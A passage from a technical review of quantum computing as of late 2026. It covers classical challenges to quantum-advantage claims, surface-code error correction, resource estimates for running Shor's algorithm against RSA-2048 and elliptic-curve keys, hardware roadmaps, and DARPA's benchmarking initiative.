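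Later sampling experiments are much harder to simulate. *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits* (2025) describes the ones run on Google's Willow chip and Quantinuum's H2 machine as likely beyond classical simulation. But calculating the score requires the ideal probabilities, which no classical computer can calculate for the hardest circuits, so teams measure the score on smaller or simpler circuits and extrapolate. IBM calls the result a "proxy of a proxy". Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?* argues that a machine with about 100 logical qubits could plausibly run a task that is hard for classical computers to do but easy for them to check, though nobody has found such a task yet.

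### Tensor networks and Pauli propagation

Most classical replies use tensor networks or Pauli propagation.

A tensor network treats each gate as a small table of numbers. A program multiplies the tables together, pair by pair, until only the answer remains. Any order gives the same answer, but a bad order produces huge intermediate tables. Suppose 70 qubits sit in a line and go through 70 layers of gates between neighbours. If the program works forwards in time, it needs a table with 2⁷⁰ entries, which no computer can store. If it works along the line, from the first qubit to the last, it only has to track the links between one qubit and the next. Each pair of neighbours interacts in every second layer, so there are 35 links, each with two possible values. The table then has 2³⁵ entries and fits into the memory of eight GPUs.

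When even the best order produces tables that are too large, the program can limit the bond dimension, which gives an approximate answer. Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Advantage*, review how such methods have performed against experiments by IBM, D-Wave and Google, and identify the kinds of system that remain difficult for these methods. The team works at Multiverse Computing, which sells tensor-network software.

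Pauli propagation works backwards from the quantity experimenters measure, such as the average magnetisation. It writes this quantity as a sum of Pauli strings, each of which specifies one of three basic measurements, or none, for every qubit. Clifford gates, such as the Hadamard gate, turn each string into exactly one string, so classical computers can simulate circuits made only of Clifford gates, even with thousands of qubits. Other gates, such as the T gate, can split one string into two, and 40 such splits give about a trillion strings.

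The program limits the number of strings by dropping those that have small weights or involve many qubits. Hardware noise helps the program because it shrinks the weights of strings that involve many qubits. *Propaq* (2026), which introduces a software package for this kind of simulation, links the recent interest in the method to its success against claims of quantum advantage.

### Seven claims and the replies

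| Claim | Task | Claimed gap | Classical reply | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2019 | Random circuit sampling, 53 qubits | 200 seconds against 10,000 years | Better samples in less time | Overtaken |
| IBM, June 2023 | Magnetisation of a 127-qubit model | No time given; standard approximations failed | Faster, more accurate simulations within weeks | Overtaken |
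| D-Wave, March 2024 preprint, March 2025 paper | Magnetic materials on an annealer | Minutes against nearly a million years | Tensor networks did well on several of the lattices | Disputed |
| Quantinuum, 2025 paper | Random circuit sampling, 56 qubits | Apparently beyond the best classical methods | No match known | Stands |
| Google, October 2025 | Out-of-time-order correlators, 65 qubits | 13,000 times faster than a supercomputer | No match known | Stands |
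| Q-CTRL, 2026 | Electrons on a 60-site line, 120 qubits | 3,000 times faster | Gap cut to 36-fold in June, closed in August | Overtaken |
| Sampling on an IBM cloud processor, September 2026 | Random circuit sampling, 78 qubits | 22 seconds against over a million years | No match known | Stands |

D-Wave's annealer changed the conditions on a set of tiny magnets within 7 or 20 nanoseconds and recorded how strongly they lined up. According to Quantum Benchmark Zoo's *Quantum simulation (Supremacy)*, the score is the error in these correlations, and exact simulations could confirm the results only for up to 64 magnets. In 2025 Joseph Tindall and colleagues used two- and three-dimensional tensor networks to simulate several of the same arrangements, reaching more than 300 qubits with modest computing resources. D-Wave objected that they had not covered all of its problems, sizes and measured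 quantities. Their simulations therefore weaken the supremacy claim but don't refute all of it.

An out-of-time-order correlator measures how a disturbance spreads. To estimate it, a quantum computer runs a circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures another qubit. Google ran this sequence twice in a row, which brings in interference that classical approximations tend to miss. It estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need 3.2 years for a calculation that took its chip about two hours. The result is a number that another quantum computer can check. Kammerlander and colleagues still included the task in their October 2026 list of super-quadratic speedups, which suggests that no classical method had matched the quantum computation by then.

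Q-CTRL, which sells error-suppression software, used an IBM processor to simulate the Hubbard model on a line of 60 sites after a quench. The run took less than three minutes, and Q-CTRL compared it with a standard tensor-network program. Rausch and Singh (2026), in *Pushing the Classical Frontier of 1D Fermi–Hubbard Quench Dynamics*, used the model's symmetries and a GPU to cut the classical time to about 100 minutes. In August, *Fast classical simulation of `Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models'* (2026) reported a calculation that worked along the line of sites instead of forwards in time and produced all 7,260 of Q-CTRL's quantities in under 166 seconds, for about $30 of GPU time. A line is the easiest shape for tensor networks, because any cut through it crosses only one link between neighbours, so this simulation was a poor test for quantum advantage.

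*Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) reports that BlueQubit, a San Francisco company, sampled random circuits with 78 qubits and 40 layers on Nighthawk, an IBM processor that anyone can use through the cloud. Two estimates of the fidelity agreed. One came from running a circuit forwards and then backwards to see whether the qubits returned to their starting values, and the other from splitting the chip into patches small enough to simulate. Both methods are indirect, so the result is hard to check, as in other large sampling experiments.

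### The Quantum Advantage Tracker

Since 2025 many of these exchanges have taken place on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public website where teams post circuits, results and running times for others to attack. Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Benchmarking quantum advantage* sorts claims by how someone could establish trust in them:

- The claim gives a physical quantity with rigorous error bars.
- The claim gives an energy that can't be lower than the true one, so the lowest entry is the best.
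- A classical computer can check the answer directly.

In a May 2026 copy of Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers*, the rules for physical quantities call for provable confidence intervals, but the entries list "N/A" for the upper and lower bounds.

The easiest answers to check come from peaked circuits, which are designed to output one particular string far more often than any other. For one 49-qubit circuit, the Quantum Advantage Tracker lists 633 seconds on an IBM machine plus 197 seconds of classical processing, against 2,400 seconds for a tensor-network program on one GPU. Both methods found the right string. A threefold lead over a single GPU is too small to be strong evidence of a quantum advantage.

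### IBM's sampling circuit, July to November 2026

The best-documented exchange on the tracker concerns one of the three results that IBM announced on July 30, 2026. It came from IBM and the University of Chicago. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, wanted a sampling task that is hard to simulate but whose fidelity they could still measure. Their method has four steps:

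1. Build a random circuit from Clifford gates only. A classical computer can simulate this circuit, so the team can measure the machine's fidelity on it directly.
2. Add check qubits that flag errors, and discard every run in which a check fails.
3. Insert T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, but only in places where the check qubits can't detect them.
4. Work out a minimum fidelity for the hard circuit from the measured fidelity of the easy one. On IBM's chips a T gate is a change in software bookkeeping and adds no noise, so the machine should make the same errors in both circuits and the checks should catch the same ones.

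The first version had 70 qubits in a line, 70 layers of two-qubit gates and 468 T gates. The machine produced 2,051 usable samples in about 16 minutes, with a fidelity of at least 0.284. IBM announced that the field was now "firmly in the quantum advantage era".

In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) replied with *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*. They worked along the line of qubits, as in the 70-qubit example above, and calculated the exact probabilities of all 2,051 published samples in 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs. The T gates didn't affect the running time, because a gate on one qubit adds no link to its neighbours. Producing new samples as good as IBM's would take less work, because only about 28 per cent of them have to be perfect. The team estimated that this would take 10.6 minutes, less time than the quantum computer took.

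The same calculation supported IBM's method of measuring the quality of its samples. The samples had a fidelity of about 0.35 when scored against the exact probabilities, consistent with the promised minimum of 0.284. The machine had done what the paper described, but classical computers could do it too.

IBM's team then replaced the line with a ring of 64 qubits, 73 layers and 314 T gates, and added all three critics as co-authors. A ring has no end to start from, so a program moving along it must track links on two sides at once. The largest table grows from 2³⁵ entries to about 2⁶⁴. Manabe and colleagues estimated that computing a single probability would take about 10²⁶ operations, or more than a century on 1,024 GPUs at the speeds they measured.

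But a different classical method worked on the ring. It replaces each T gate with an extra qubit, then eliminates the qubits one at a time in an order that keeps the tables small. K. Renaud used it to calculate the probabilities of IBM's ring samples and published the program on the tracker. In November, Qiu and colleagues used an improved version to produce 1,389 samples, the same number as IBM, on one computer with eight GPUs. This took 864 seconds, compared with 870 for IBM's machine. The classical samples had a fidelity of at least 0.908, compared with at least 0.349 for IBM's.

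The error checks made the classical calculation easier. IBM could put T gates only where the checks would not detect them, and the checks detect least near the end of the circuit, so 278 of the 314 T gates are in the last ten layers and only one is in the first 50. A late T gate can affect few other qubits before the measurement, so it adds little to the classical calculation.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated an earlier 70-qubit circuit that had no T gates and was hard to simulate only because of an unusual choice of final measurement. Its designers had estimated classical running times of up to 10²⁵ seconds. But its qubits are so strongly entangled that half of the output bits are fair coin flips. A program can draw those bits without simulating the circuit and get the other half from a table with 2³⁵ entries.

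| Circuit, 2026 | IBM's machine | Classical computers |
|---|---|---|
| Line of 70 qubits, no T gates (April) | 1,726 samples in 32 minutes, fidelity about 0.37 | 1,726 near-perfect samples in 21 minutes on 8 GPUs |
| Line of 70 qubits, 468 T gates (July) | 2,051 samples in 16 minutes, fidelity at least 0.284 | Exact probabilities of all samples in 37 minutes on 256 GPUs |
| Ring of 64 qubits, 314 T gates (September) | 1,389 samples in 14.5 minutes, fidelity at least 0.349 | 1,389 samples in 14.4 minutes on 8 GPUs, fidelity at least 0.908 |
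| Ring of 64 qubits, 35 T gates in the first half (November) | Fidelity at least 0.162 | No match known |

IBM's team posted the last circuit on November 10, within a week of the classical result for the September ring. The best order that Qiu and colleagues found for it needs a table with 2⁶¹ entries, and their program can handle about 2⁴⁰. In exchange for the extra early T gates, the new circuit has seven check qubits instead of 12 and less than half the guaranteed fidelity of the September ring. Qiu and colleagues don't think this trade-off always holds, and they expect the next contest to be over whether a circuit can have both many early T gates and a strong guarantee.

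### The driven magnet

IBM's other two results are values of physical quantities. In *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (2026), Leviatan, Watad and colleagues from the software company Qedma, RIKEN, BlueQubit and IBM simulated a network of tiny magnets that repeatedly receives the same sequence of pulses. Most systems treated this way soon heat up until their magnetisation averages to zero, but this one kept oscillating with a period of about four pulse cycles.

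The team wanted to know whether the oscillation would survive in a very large system. Exact classical simulations of 21, 28 and 35 qubits were compatible with either answer. When the team added quantum runs with 51 and 74 qubits, the fitted size of the oscillation levelled off at about 0.01 instead of falling to zero. This result applies to ladder-shaped networks like the ones they ran and depends on the formula they chose for the fit.

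To correct for noise, the team used error mitigation, which combines many noisy runs into an estimate of the noise-free average. The more rigorous method cancels the errors using a measured model of the machine's noise, but it needs so many runs that it was practical only up to cycle 16. For cycles up to 30, the team varied the amount of noise and extrapolated the results to zero noise. Quantinuum's machines gave matching results for the few cycles the team repeated on them.

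The classical comparison was unusually thorough. Two-dimensional tensor networks agreed with the quantum results for about 12 cycles, after which runs with different bond dimensions diverged. A Pauli propagation simulation on 12,888 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer tracked about a trillion Pauli strings, but two runs with different cut-offs diverged after about seven cycles. In a 21-qubit test, the method reproduced the oscillation only when it kept 10 to 20 per cent of all possible strings. For 51 qubits, the same share would be about 10³⁰ strings. Tindall, whose simulations had challenged IBM's claims in 2023 and D-Wave's in 2025, gave the team feedback on its own.

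As of early December 2026, no classical paper seems to have reproduced the late cycles. Four months is a short time for a reply, and classical results can appear on the tracker before anyone writes a paper, so this claim could still prove wrong.

### The echo

In *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification* (Barron, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), a team led by IBM and the software company Algorithmiq measured a quantity called the operator Loschmidt echo on 56 qubits. The machine runs a system forwards, slightly disturbs some of the qubits, and then runs the system backwards. The echo is the share of the original signal that comes back.

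The echo can be corrected for noise because its value without a disturbance should be exactly 1, so any shortfall must come from errors. If the machine returns 0.4 without a disturbance and 0.3 with one, the corrected echo is 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 0.75. This assumes that noise weakens both signals by the same factor. The team tested this by repeating the measurement with different chips, gate speeds and amounts of added noise. The raw signals varied by a factor of two, but the corrected ones all lay within 0.03 of one another. This is good evidence that the corrected results are consistent, though the test would not reveal an error common to all the settings.

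The classical methods disagreed. Tensor networks matched the quantum results when the two halves of the circuit nearly cancelled, and a random-sampling version of Pauli propagation came close when they cancelled least. Between these extremes, neither method matched the quantum results, and the tensor-network answers kept changing as the team raised the bond dimension.

Results for three earlier echo circuits on the tracker make it easier to judge which method to trust:

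| Circuit | Quantum computer | Tensor network | Random sampling on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 qubits, 648 gates | 0.824 | 0.822 | 0.808 |
| 49 qubits, 1,296 gates | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 70 qubits, 1,872 gates | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

For the smallest circuit, two tensor-network runs with very different bond dimensions gave almost the same answer, so 0.82 is probably right. The quantum computer came closer to it than the laptop did. For the larger circuits, the quantum computer and the laptop roughly agree and the tensor network is the outlier, so the quantum value is probably the best of the three. But the laptop's answer was within about 10 per cent of the quantum value and took 32 minutes, compared with 74 minutes for the quantum computer on the largest circuit. The quantum computer's greater accuracy matters only to someone who needs an error smaller than about 10 per cent.

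As with the magnet, no classical paper settling the 56-qubit case seems to have appeared by early December.

### How secure the standing claims are, and what they are good for

A claim can be overturned even when the claimed gap is huge. Google's 2019 estimate implied that its chip was more than a billion times faster than a supercomputer, but it was wrong, partly because it assumed the supercomputer had too little memory for a better method. The estimate for the September 2026 experiment on IBM's cloud processor assumed unlimited memory, and it was still more than a million years for a supercomputer. Claims of this type are the most likely to last. The magnet and echo claims are less secure because they depend on particular approximations failing, and a better approximation could appear at any time.

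The secure claims are also the least useful. Samples from a random circuit have no known use apart from producing certified random numbers. The magnet and echo experiments give the kind of answer that physicists want, but the teams designed both problems to suit their machines. Leviatan and colleagues chose a network that matches the wiring of IBM's chip, then searched for pulse settings that gave both a visible signal and plenty of entanglement. Their result applies to that model and doesn't predict the behaviour of any known material.

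Claims that have held up are better evidence about hardware. IBM's September ring experiment ran 2,644 two-qubit gates on 76 qubits, and the samples that passed the checks had a fidelity above a third. That result is useful to engineers planning larger machines, even though a classical computer has since done the same task.

This method would not work for longer programs. About one run in 2,600 of the September circuit passed all 12 checks. Because the checks are yes-or-no, a run ruined by many errors still passes all of them by luck about once in 4,096 tries. In a much longer program, errors would ruin nearly every run, and almost all the runs that passed would be bad. Qiu and colleagues conclude more generally that the quality of the accepted runs falls as circuits grow, even if the machine still accepts enough of them. The 64-site Hubbard quench, one of the smallest calculations in Google's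 review that physicists would want, needs about a million Toffoli gates. A machine can run a program that long only if it corrects errors along the way.

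## How big a machine is needed, and when it might exist

Correcting errors during a run takes many extra qubits, and breaking RSA encryption is the best example for working out how many. Researchers have repeatedly estimated the resources it requires since about 2010, often with nearly the same hardware assumptions, so the effect of each improvement is easy to see.

### What one logical qubit costs

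The best-studied error-correcting code is the surface code. It stores one logical qubit in a square patch with d data qubits along each side, where d is called the code distance. The patch also contains d² − 1 check qubits, for a total of 2d² − 1 physical qubits. In each round of checks, which takes about a microsecond on superconducting hardware, the machine measures a joint property of the two or four data qubits around each check qubit. An error changes the results of nearby checks, and a classical program called a decoder uses the pattern of changes to work out which errors most likely occurred.

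The decoder fails when errors line up across more than half of the patch, because the pattern then looks as if the other half had gone wrong. At distance 3 this takes two errors, at distance 5 three, and in general (d + 1)/2. This leads to a rule of thumb:

logical error per round ≈ 0.1 × (p / 0.01)^((d + 1)/2)

Here p is the error rate of the physical operations, and 0.01 is roughly the threshold. Above the threshold, a larger patch raises the logical error rate, because the extra qubits bring in more errors than the code removes. Below it, adding 2 to the distance divides the logical error rate by the same factor each time, which is ten when there is one physical error per 1,000 operations.

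Gates require additional qubits and time. Clifford gates need few extra resources in the surface code, but each Toffoli gate uses up specially prepared qubits called magic states, which the machine makes in dedicated areas called factories. After each Toffoli gate, the machine must also wait for the decoder before it can continue. Many running-time estimates assume 10 microseconds per Toffoli gate because that is a typical allowance for this wait.

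### Shor's algorithm in outline

An RSA public key contains a number N that is the product of two secret primes. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, use N = 77 as an example:

1. Pick a random number, such as 18, and consider the remainders of its powers on division by 77. They run 18, 16, 57 and so on, and first return to 1 at the 30th power. The sequence therefore repeats every 30 steps.
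2. To find this period, a quantum computer puts 13 qubits into an equal mixture of all exponents from 0 to 8,191. It calculates the remainder for every exponent in superposition.
3. The quantum Fourier transform makes the amplitudes cancel almost everywhere except near multiples of 8,192/30, or about 273.07.
4. Measuring the 13 qubits might give 1,911. Dividing by 8,192 gives 0.2333, and the closest fraction with a denominator below 77 is 7/30, so the period is 30.
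5. Take half the period. The 15th power of 18 leaves the remainder 43. The numbers on either side are 42, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and 44, which shares the factor 11.

Some attempts fail. Measuring 1,638 would give the fraction 1/5 and the wrong period, and starting with 15 instead of 18 gives a period of 5, which has no whole-number half. A few more tries solve both problems. Only steps 2 to 4 need a quantum computer, and nearly all the gates are in step 2.

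Shor's algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much web traffic. The public key is a point on a curve, reached by adding a known starting point to itself a secret number of times, and the algorithm finds that number. These keys usually have only 256 bits, so the calculation is much shorter.

### Adding up the qubits for RSA-2048

Suppose a machine has to protect 1,400 logical qubits for a week, with one round of checks per microsecond. That makes about 6 × 10¹¹ rounds and 8.5 × 10¹⁴ chances for a logical qubit to fail. To succeed about 90 per cent of the time, the machine needs a logical error rate near 10⁻¹⁶ per qubit per round. With one physical error per 1,000 operations, the rule gives a code distance of 29. Each logical qubit then needs 1,681 physical qubits, so all 1,400 need 2.4 million, not counting the factories.

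The physical error rate matters enormously, as the same sum shows for other values.

| Physical errors | Distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Total for 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 449 | 0.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29 | 1,681 | 2.4 million |
| 3 in 1,000 | 57 | 6,497 | 9 million |
| 5 in 1,000 | 99 | 19,601 | 27 million |

Nearly all published estimates for superconducting machines use the round-number error rate in the second row. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) replaces it with error rates measured on real chips. The median requirement for RSA-2048 is then about 4.6 times the usual figure, and the 90 per cent range spans a factor of about 40. An estimate of "a million qubits" therefore assumes a quality of qubit that large chips have not yet reached.

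### How Gidney got below one million

Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that this would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025) reduced the estimate to under one million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, using the same hardware assumptions, but the calculation would take days instead of hours.

The largest saving is in logical qubits, which fell from about 6,200 to 1,399. The older method calculated with full 2,048-bit numbers. Gidney's method, which builds on a 2024 idea by Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher, calculates remainders after dividing by many small primes of about 21 bits each. It combines the remainders into a running total and keeps only the leading 33 bits. The total is slightly wrong, but its repeating pattern is still clear enough to give the factors. Most of the remaining logical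 qubits hold the exponent and are idle nearly all the time.

Gidney packs idle logical qubits more tightly by storing them in smaller patches and using checks that cover whole groups of patches to repair a patch that fails. This takes 430 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of 1,352.

| Part of the machine | Patches or qubits | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| Idle storage | 1,280 logical qubits at 430 each | 550,400 |
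| Active qubits | 131 at 1,352 each | 177,112 |
| Factories and workspace | 126 patches at 1,352 each | 170,352 |
| Total | | 897,864 |

The same design would need 2.1 million qubits if it used ordinary patches throughout. The factories are also much smaller than in 2019, because preparing magic states now takes fewer resources.

The distance here is 25 instead of 29. The calculation consists of about nine separate 12-hour runs, and a logical error spoils only the run it occurs in, so an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ is enough to give each run a 93 per cent chance of success. The rule of thumb would give a distance of 27, but Gidney's projections for the surface code are slightly better. The whole job takes about five days. Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about the hardware.

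### The estimates of 2026

Later estimates mostly support this. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (November 2026) estimates that the same kind of superconducting machine would still need a million qubits to break RSA-2048, but cuts the time to 2.7 days. The much lower estimates assume different hardware.

| Target | Source | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million superconducting | 8 hours |
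| RSA-2048 | Gidney | under 1 million superconducting | under a week |
| RSA-2048 | *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* | 3.2 million superconducting | 16 hours |
| RSA-2048 | Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* | 102,000 atoms | 97 days |
| RSA-2048 | Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 cat qubits | 3.1 days |
| 256-bit curve | Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* | under 500,000 superconducting | 18 to 23 minutes |
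| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues | 26,000 atoms | about 10 days |
| 256-bit curve | Pappalardo and colleagues | 29,588 cat qubits | 1 hour |

The estimates for atoms rely on codes denser than the surface code. A surface-code patch holds one logical qubit, but one of the codes that Cain and colleagues use packs 1,480 logical qubits into 5,278 data atoms, fewer than four each. This code's checks involve atoms that are far apart, which is possible because lasers can move the atoms. To calculate with qubits packed this way, the machine has to transfer a few at a time to a separate processing zone, so small machines are very slow. Breaking the 256-bit curve would take nearly three years on about 10,000 atoms, roughly 100 times longer than on 26,000. These times assume one round of checks per millisecond, but recent experiments took several milliseconds per round.

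Superconducting chips could also use dense codes, but only with extra wiring between distant qubits. A design called Pinnacle could break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 qubits, according to published estimates. Babbush and Zalcman's team at Google object that every qubit would need ten connections in a layout that cannot be flat, and that nobody has simulated the codes thoroughly or found a fast decoder for them. They think half a million ordinary qubits would be a more feasible way to break the 256-bit curve.

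As in the FeMo-cofactor estimates, the weak point for cat qubits is the assumption that a 0 almost never flips to a 1. The design by Pappalardo and colleagues, mostly at Alice & Bob, requires a qubit to go about 100 years between such flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If the time were only an hour, the machine would need an extra layer of error correction and about 45,000 qubits. That is still far fewer than a million, so cat qubits would be attractive even if they fell well short of 100 years.

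The number of gates needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography has fallen fastest. In March, Google's team reported two circuits. The smaller one needs 1,200 logical qubits and runs 90 million Toffoli gates, while the other uses 250 more qubits to cut the gate count to 70 million. The team withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers, and published a cryptographic proof that they work. But by June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) had made comparable circuits public, and entrants to a public contest described in *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) then improved on both. By November, the best estimate for a full run was about 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million gates.

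*How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) splits the calculation into 102 shorter runs, each with 1,246 qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. Logical qubits have much less time to fail in a shorter run. But by the rule of thumb, an error budget four times looser saves only about one step of code distance, so the machine would be only modestly smaller. The total work is also almost nine times as large. Even with better algorithms, a machine would probably need thousands of good physical qubits at the very least.

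### A use that passes every check and loses its market

Code-breaking has none of the technical weaknesses of the other applications. The input and output are both short numbers, and the answer is easy to check. The speedup is far larger than quadratic, and the limits of classical methods are well understood. In 2020 a team spent about 2,700 core-years factoring an 829-bit number, and the difficulty grows steeply with the length of the number. Real keys supply the problems to solve, so nobody has to search for a suitable one.

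The commercial problem with code-breaking is that its targets can switch to other encryption. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first standards for post-quantum encryption, which should resist quantum computers. Its draft timetable discourages the use of vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbids it after 2035. Gidney supports those dates because he would rather not have security depend on slow progress, though he does not expect a large enough machine by 2030. Post-quantum encryption already protects part of internet traffic. Each lower estimate of the machine size needed gives the remaining users another reason to switch, so there will probably be fewer worthwhile targets by the time code-breaking machines exist.

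Some targets can't switch to quantum-resistant cryptography. Intelligence agencies may have recorded encrypted messages that will still matter in ten years. Old Bitcoin addresses with visible public keys hold more than 1.7 million bitcoins, many of them belonging to people who have lost their private keys. Google's team suggests that governments could regulate the recovery of these coins as a form of salvage. Stealing a coin while its owner is spending it is harder, because the attacker has about ten minutes on average. Google estimates that a machine would need about nine minutes if it had prepared the first half of the calculation in advance.

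Such an attack also needs fast hardware. It would use about half a million magic states a second. The factories that produce them would need 25,000 physical qubits if a round of error correction lasts a microsecond, and 2.5 million if it lasts 100 microseconds. Machines built from atoms or ions have slower rounds, so they are more likely to threaten old, exposed keys first.

### The machines of late 2026

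The largest gate-based quantum computers have a little over 1,000 physical qubits. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) lists IBM's Condor chip with 1,121 and Atom Computing's array with 1,180. The machines with the best error correction are smaller. Quantinuum's Helios has 98 trapped ions, Google's Willow has 105 superconducting qubits, and other groups have run computations on up to about 500 neutral atoms. Researchers have also trapped 6,100 neutral atoms at once, but without running computations on them.

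Counts of logical qubits make machines look closer to the target than they are. *Quantum Horizon* gives 48 for Helios and up to 96 for a neutral-atom system built by Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, describes 30 logical qubits made from 80 atoms at distance 2. At that distance, a check can detect an error but not locate it, so the operator can only discard the run. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* on the news site GCN, calls IBM's 70 logical qubits "error corrected", although IBM's team also discarded the faulty runs.

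A fairer measure is how reliable a logical qubit is when no runs are discarded. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) tested this on Helios with a code related to the surface code, in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*.

| Distance | Ions per logical qubit | Logical error per round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 5.5 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 37 | 3.8 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 73 | about 5 in a million |

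Each step cut the error about twelvefold. The best figure rests on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each. The decoding was done after the runs, though decoders fast enough to keep up with the machine did nearly as well. If the trend continued, an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would take nine more steps, to distance 25, and about 940 ions per logical qubit. A machine with 1,400 logical qubits would then need about 1.3 million ions, similar to the surface-code total. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, quoted by Rojas, expects useful fault tolerance to take "less than a million physical qubits" of this quality.

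However, Google's team estimates that basic operations on ions and atoms are 100 to 1,000 times slower than on superconducting chips. At that speed, Gidney's five-day calculation would take between one and 14 years, unless several machines shared the runs. Helios has also shown this reliability only for storing qubits and, at distances 3 and 5, for Clifford gates. A full calculation also needs a steady supply of magic states.

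The gap is therefore about a thousandfold in physical qubits for an ordinary superconducting design. For cat qubits or atoms, it is only 20- to 50-fold compared with today's largest arrays, but nobody has yet combined the performance those designs need in one machine.

### Whether error correction will keep working

Gil Kalai, the mathematician who doubts that fault tolerance is possible, argues that a small noisy quantum computer has less computing power than an ordinary computer, and too little to make high-quality logical qubits. If he is right, engineers will be unable to lower error rates far enough for error-correcting codes to become useful. Kalai also expects errors to affect many interacting qubits together, whereas the rule of thumb assumes that errors are mostly independent.

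The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov made a different objection in a 2018 article. A machine with 1,000 qubits has about 10³⁰⁰ amplitudes, more than the number of particles in the observable universe, and Dyakonov doubts that anyone can control so many continuously varying quantities.

Error correction answers Dyakonov's objection by turning small continuous errors into rare yes-or-no errors, so nobody has to control the amplitudes one by one. Suppose a gate turns a qubit slightly too far, so that the amplitude for an unwanted flip is 0.01. The next round of checks has a 99.99 per cent chance of showing no error, in which case the qubit returns to its correct state. Otherwise the checks show a complete flip, which the decoder can correct.

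Experiments are the best answer to Kalai. In 2024 Google showed on Willow that each increase in code distance, from 3 to 5 and from 5 to 7, cut the logical error by a factor of about 2.1. The twelvefold steps on Helios are much stronger evidence. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports a separate Helios experiment with another code, in which going from distance 3 to 6 cut the error 4.5-fold. If a floor exists, it must lie below these error rates. Lavasani and colleagues also looked for errors that occur together and found significant correlations only within a round and between neighbouring rounds.

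These tests can't rule out rare events. The distance-7 runs on Helios covered 580,000 rounds, so a burst of errors that came once in a billion rounds would almost certainly have been missed. In a 2024 study, Google saw such bursts about once an hour when it ran a simpler code for billions of rounds. At that rate, a 12-hour RSA run would have about a dozen, and any one could ruin it. Engineers have reduced similar bursts by changing the hardware, so this looks more like a hard engineering problem than a fundamental limit. But the evidence for logical error rates near 10⁻¹⁵ is still an extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude.

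### Roadmaps and DARPA's test

IBM's plan, published in June 2025, is the most specific. IBM promised a machine called Starling in 2029, with 200 logical qubits able to run 100 million gates, and one called Blue Jay in 2033, with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion gates. Quantinuum also aims for a fully fault-tolerant machine in 2029, with hundreds of logical qubits. IonQ, which builds trapped-ion machines, plans two million physical qubits in 2030, about 20,000 times as many as its 2025 system had. In a more restrained review for Google, Babbush and King report that experimentalists expect today's technology to reach at least hundreds of logical qubits.

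If Starling works as planned, it could run the 64-site Hubbard quench, but it would have too few qubits for a 256-bit curve. Blue Jay would be large enough for the curve and about the right size for RSA-2048, which needs roughly 700 million Toffoli gates per run, provided that IBM's billion gates can be Toffolis. On IBM's schedule, code-breaking would become possible around 2033. Companies have a mixed record of meeting such dates, and all these plans require much faster growth than in the past few years, so the later 2030s seem at least as likely.

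Pappalardo and colleagues propose breaking a 512-bit version of an older encryption method as an interim milestone. This would take 208 logical qubits and about five million Toffoli gates per run. Classical computers can already do it, but a quantum computer would have to use every component of the RSA attack, so success would prove much more than a higher count of logical qubits would.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, runs the most thorough outside review. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative began in 2024 to determine whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose results are worth more than the machine costs to build and run. In Stage A, companies describe their design. In Stage B, government experts spend about a year examining the plan for building it, including the parts nobody has made yet. In Stage C, they test the hardware. DARPA announced in November 2025 that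 11 companies, including IBM and Quantinuum, had reached Stage B. The reviewers found these companies' plans plausible enough to examine closely, but don't necessarily expect the machines to work.

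## Whether the answer is worth what it costs

DARPA's reviewers want to know whether a quantum computer's results will be worth more than the machine costs. Anyone who could rent one would start with the simpler question of whether ordinary computers give the same answer for less money.

### The break-even price

The break-even price is the hourly rent for a quantum computer at which a job costs the same as it would on classical computers. You get it by dividing the classical cost by the quantum running time. If a job costs $5,000 on rented classical computers and takes a quantum computer ten hours, the break-even price is $500 an hour. At any higher rent, the classical computers are cheaper.

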